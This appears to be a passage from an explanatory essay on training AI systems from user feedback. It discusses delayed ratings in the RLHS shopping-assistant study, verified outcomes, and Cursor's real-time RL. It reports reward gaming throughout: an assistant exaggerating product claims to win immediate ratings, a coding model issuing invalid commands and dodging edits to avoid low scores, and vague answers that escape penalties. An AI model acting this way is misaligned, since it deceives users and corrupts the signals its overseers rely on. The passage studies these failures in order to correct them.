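Feedback from users can still improve a system. Peng and colleagues built a reward model from users' reactions, and the language model they trained with it did better on standard benchmarks. When simulated shoppers reacted plainly to the true outcome, Kongsilp's first reader also worked fairly well, with four of five runs scoring 34 to 59 after two weeks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that after Cursor trained its coding model on users' responses, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code. Programmers can run the code they receive, so they can notice a failure more easily than most users.

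When users can't check a result immediately, one remedy is to ask for their verdict after they have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this with shopping assistants. They trained one assistant on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer wanted.

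Let $u(o)$ be the value of an outcome $o$ to the customer. An immediate rating reflects $\mathbb{E}_{o\sim b}[u(o)]$, where $b$ is what the customer expects after talking to the assistant. A rating after the simulation reflects $\mathbb{E}_{o\sim w}[u(o)]$, where $w$ comes from a simulator that does not use the assistant's claims. The assistant can therefore raise the immediate rating by exaggerating, but it can raise the later rating only by helping the customer make a better decision.

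Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two trained assistants. The "true value" in the table is −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
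| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A test of immediate satisfaction would have shown almost no difference between the two assistants, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence for delaying the rating, but a language model playing the customer produced the ratings used in training, and the researchers set the shopping requirements for the people in the study. The simulator also needs correct information. If it relied on last week's stock figures, it would approve the same false answers as the shopper, even though the assistant would gain nothing by exaggerating.

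Learning from real delayed outcomes would avoid the need for a simulator. Kongsilp proposes using what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, but has not tested this. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Waiting helps only if users eventually learn the truth, and most of the Claude users with false beliefs showed no sign of having learned it.

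Verified outcomes don't depend on what users notice. Kongsilp used only these outcomes to judge success and found lasting gains in the simulated shop but mixed results in customer service. Because most shops can verify only some outcomes, Kongsilp recommends combining them with users' reactions, but didn't test this combination in any of the 127 runs. The first outcomes to verify are those customers can't check themselves, such as stock figures and bookings.

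A system can also exploit gaps in a reward based on behaviour. Cursor at first discarded any example in which its model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after they noticed the model was making fewer edits.

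Any feedback model that does not judge unclear reactions creates a similar incentive. If the system drops those conversations from training, an assistant can avoid low rewards by giving vague answers that leave the shopper with nothing definite to say. Giving unclear cases a reward of 0 removes this advantage but, as described earlier for silence, can rank a good answer below a bad one.
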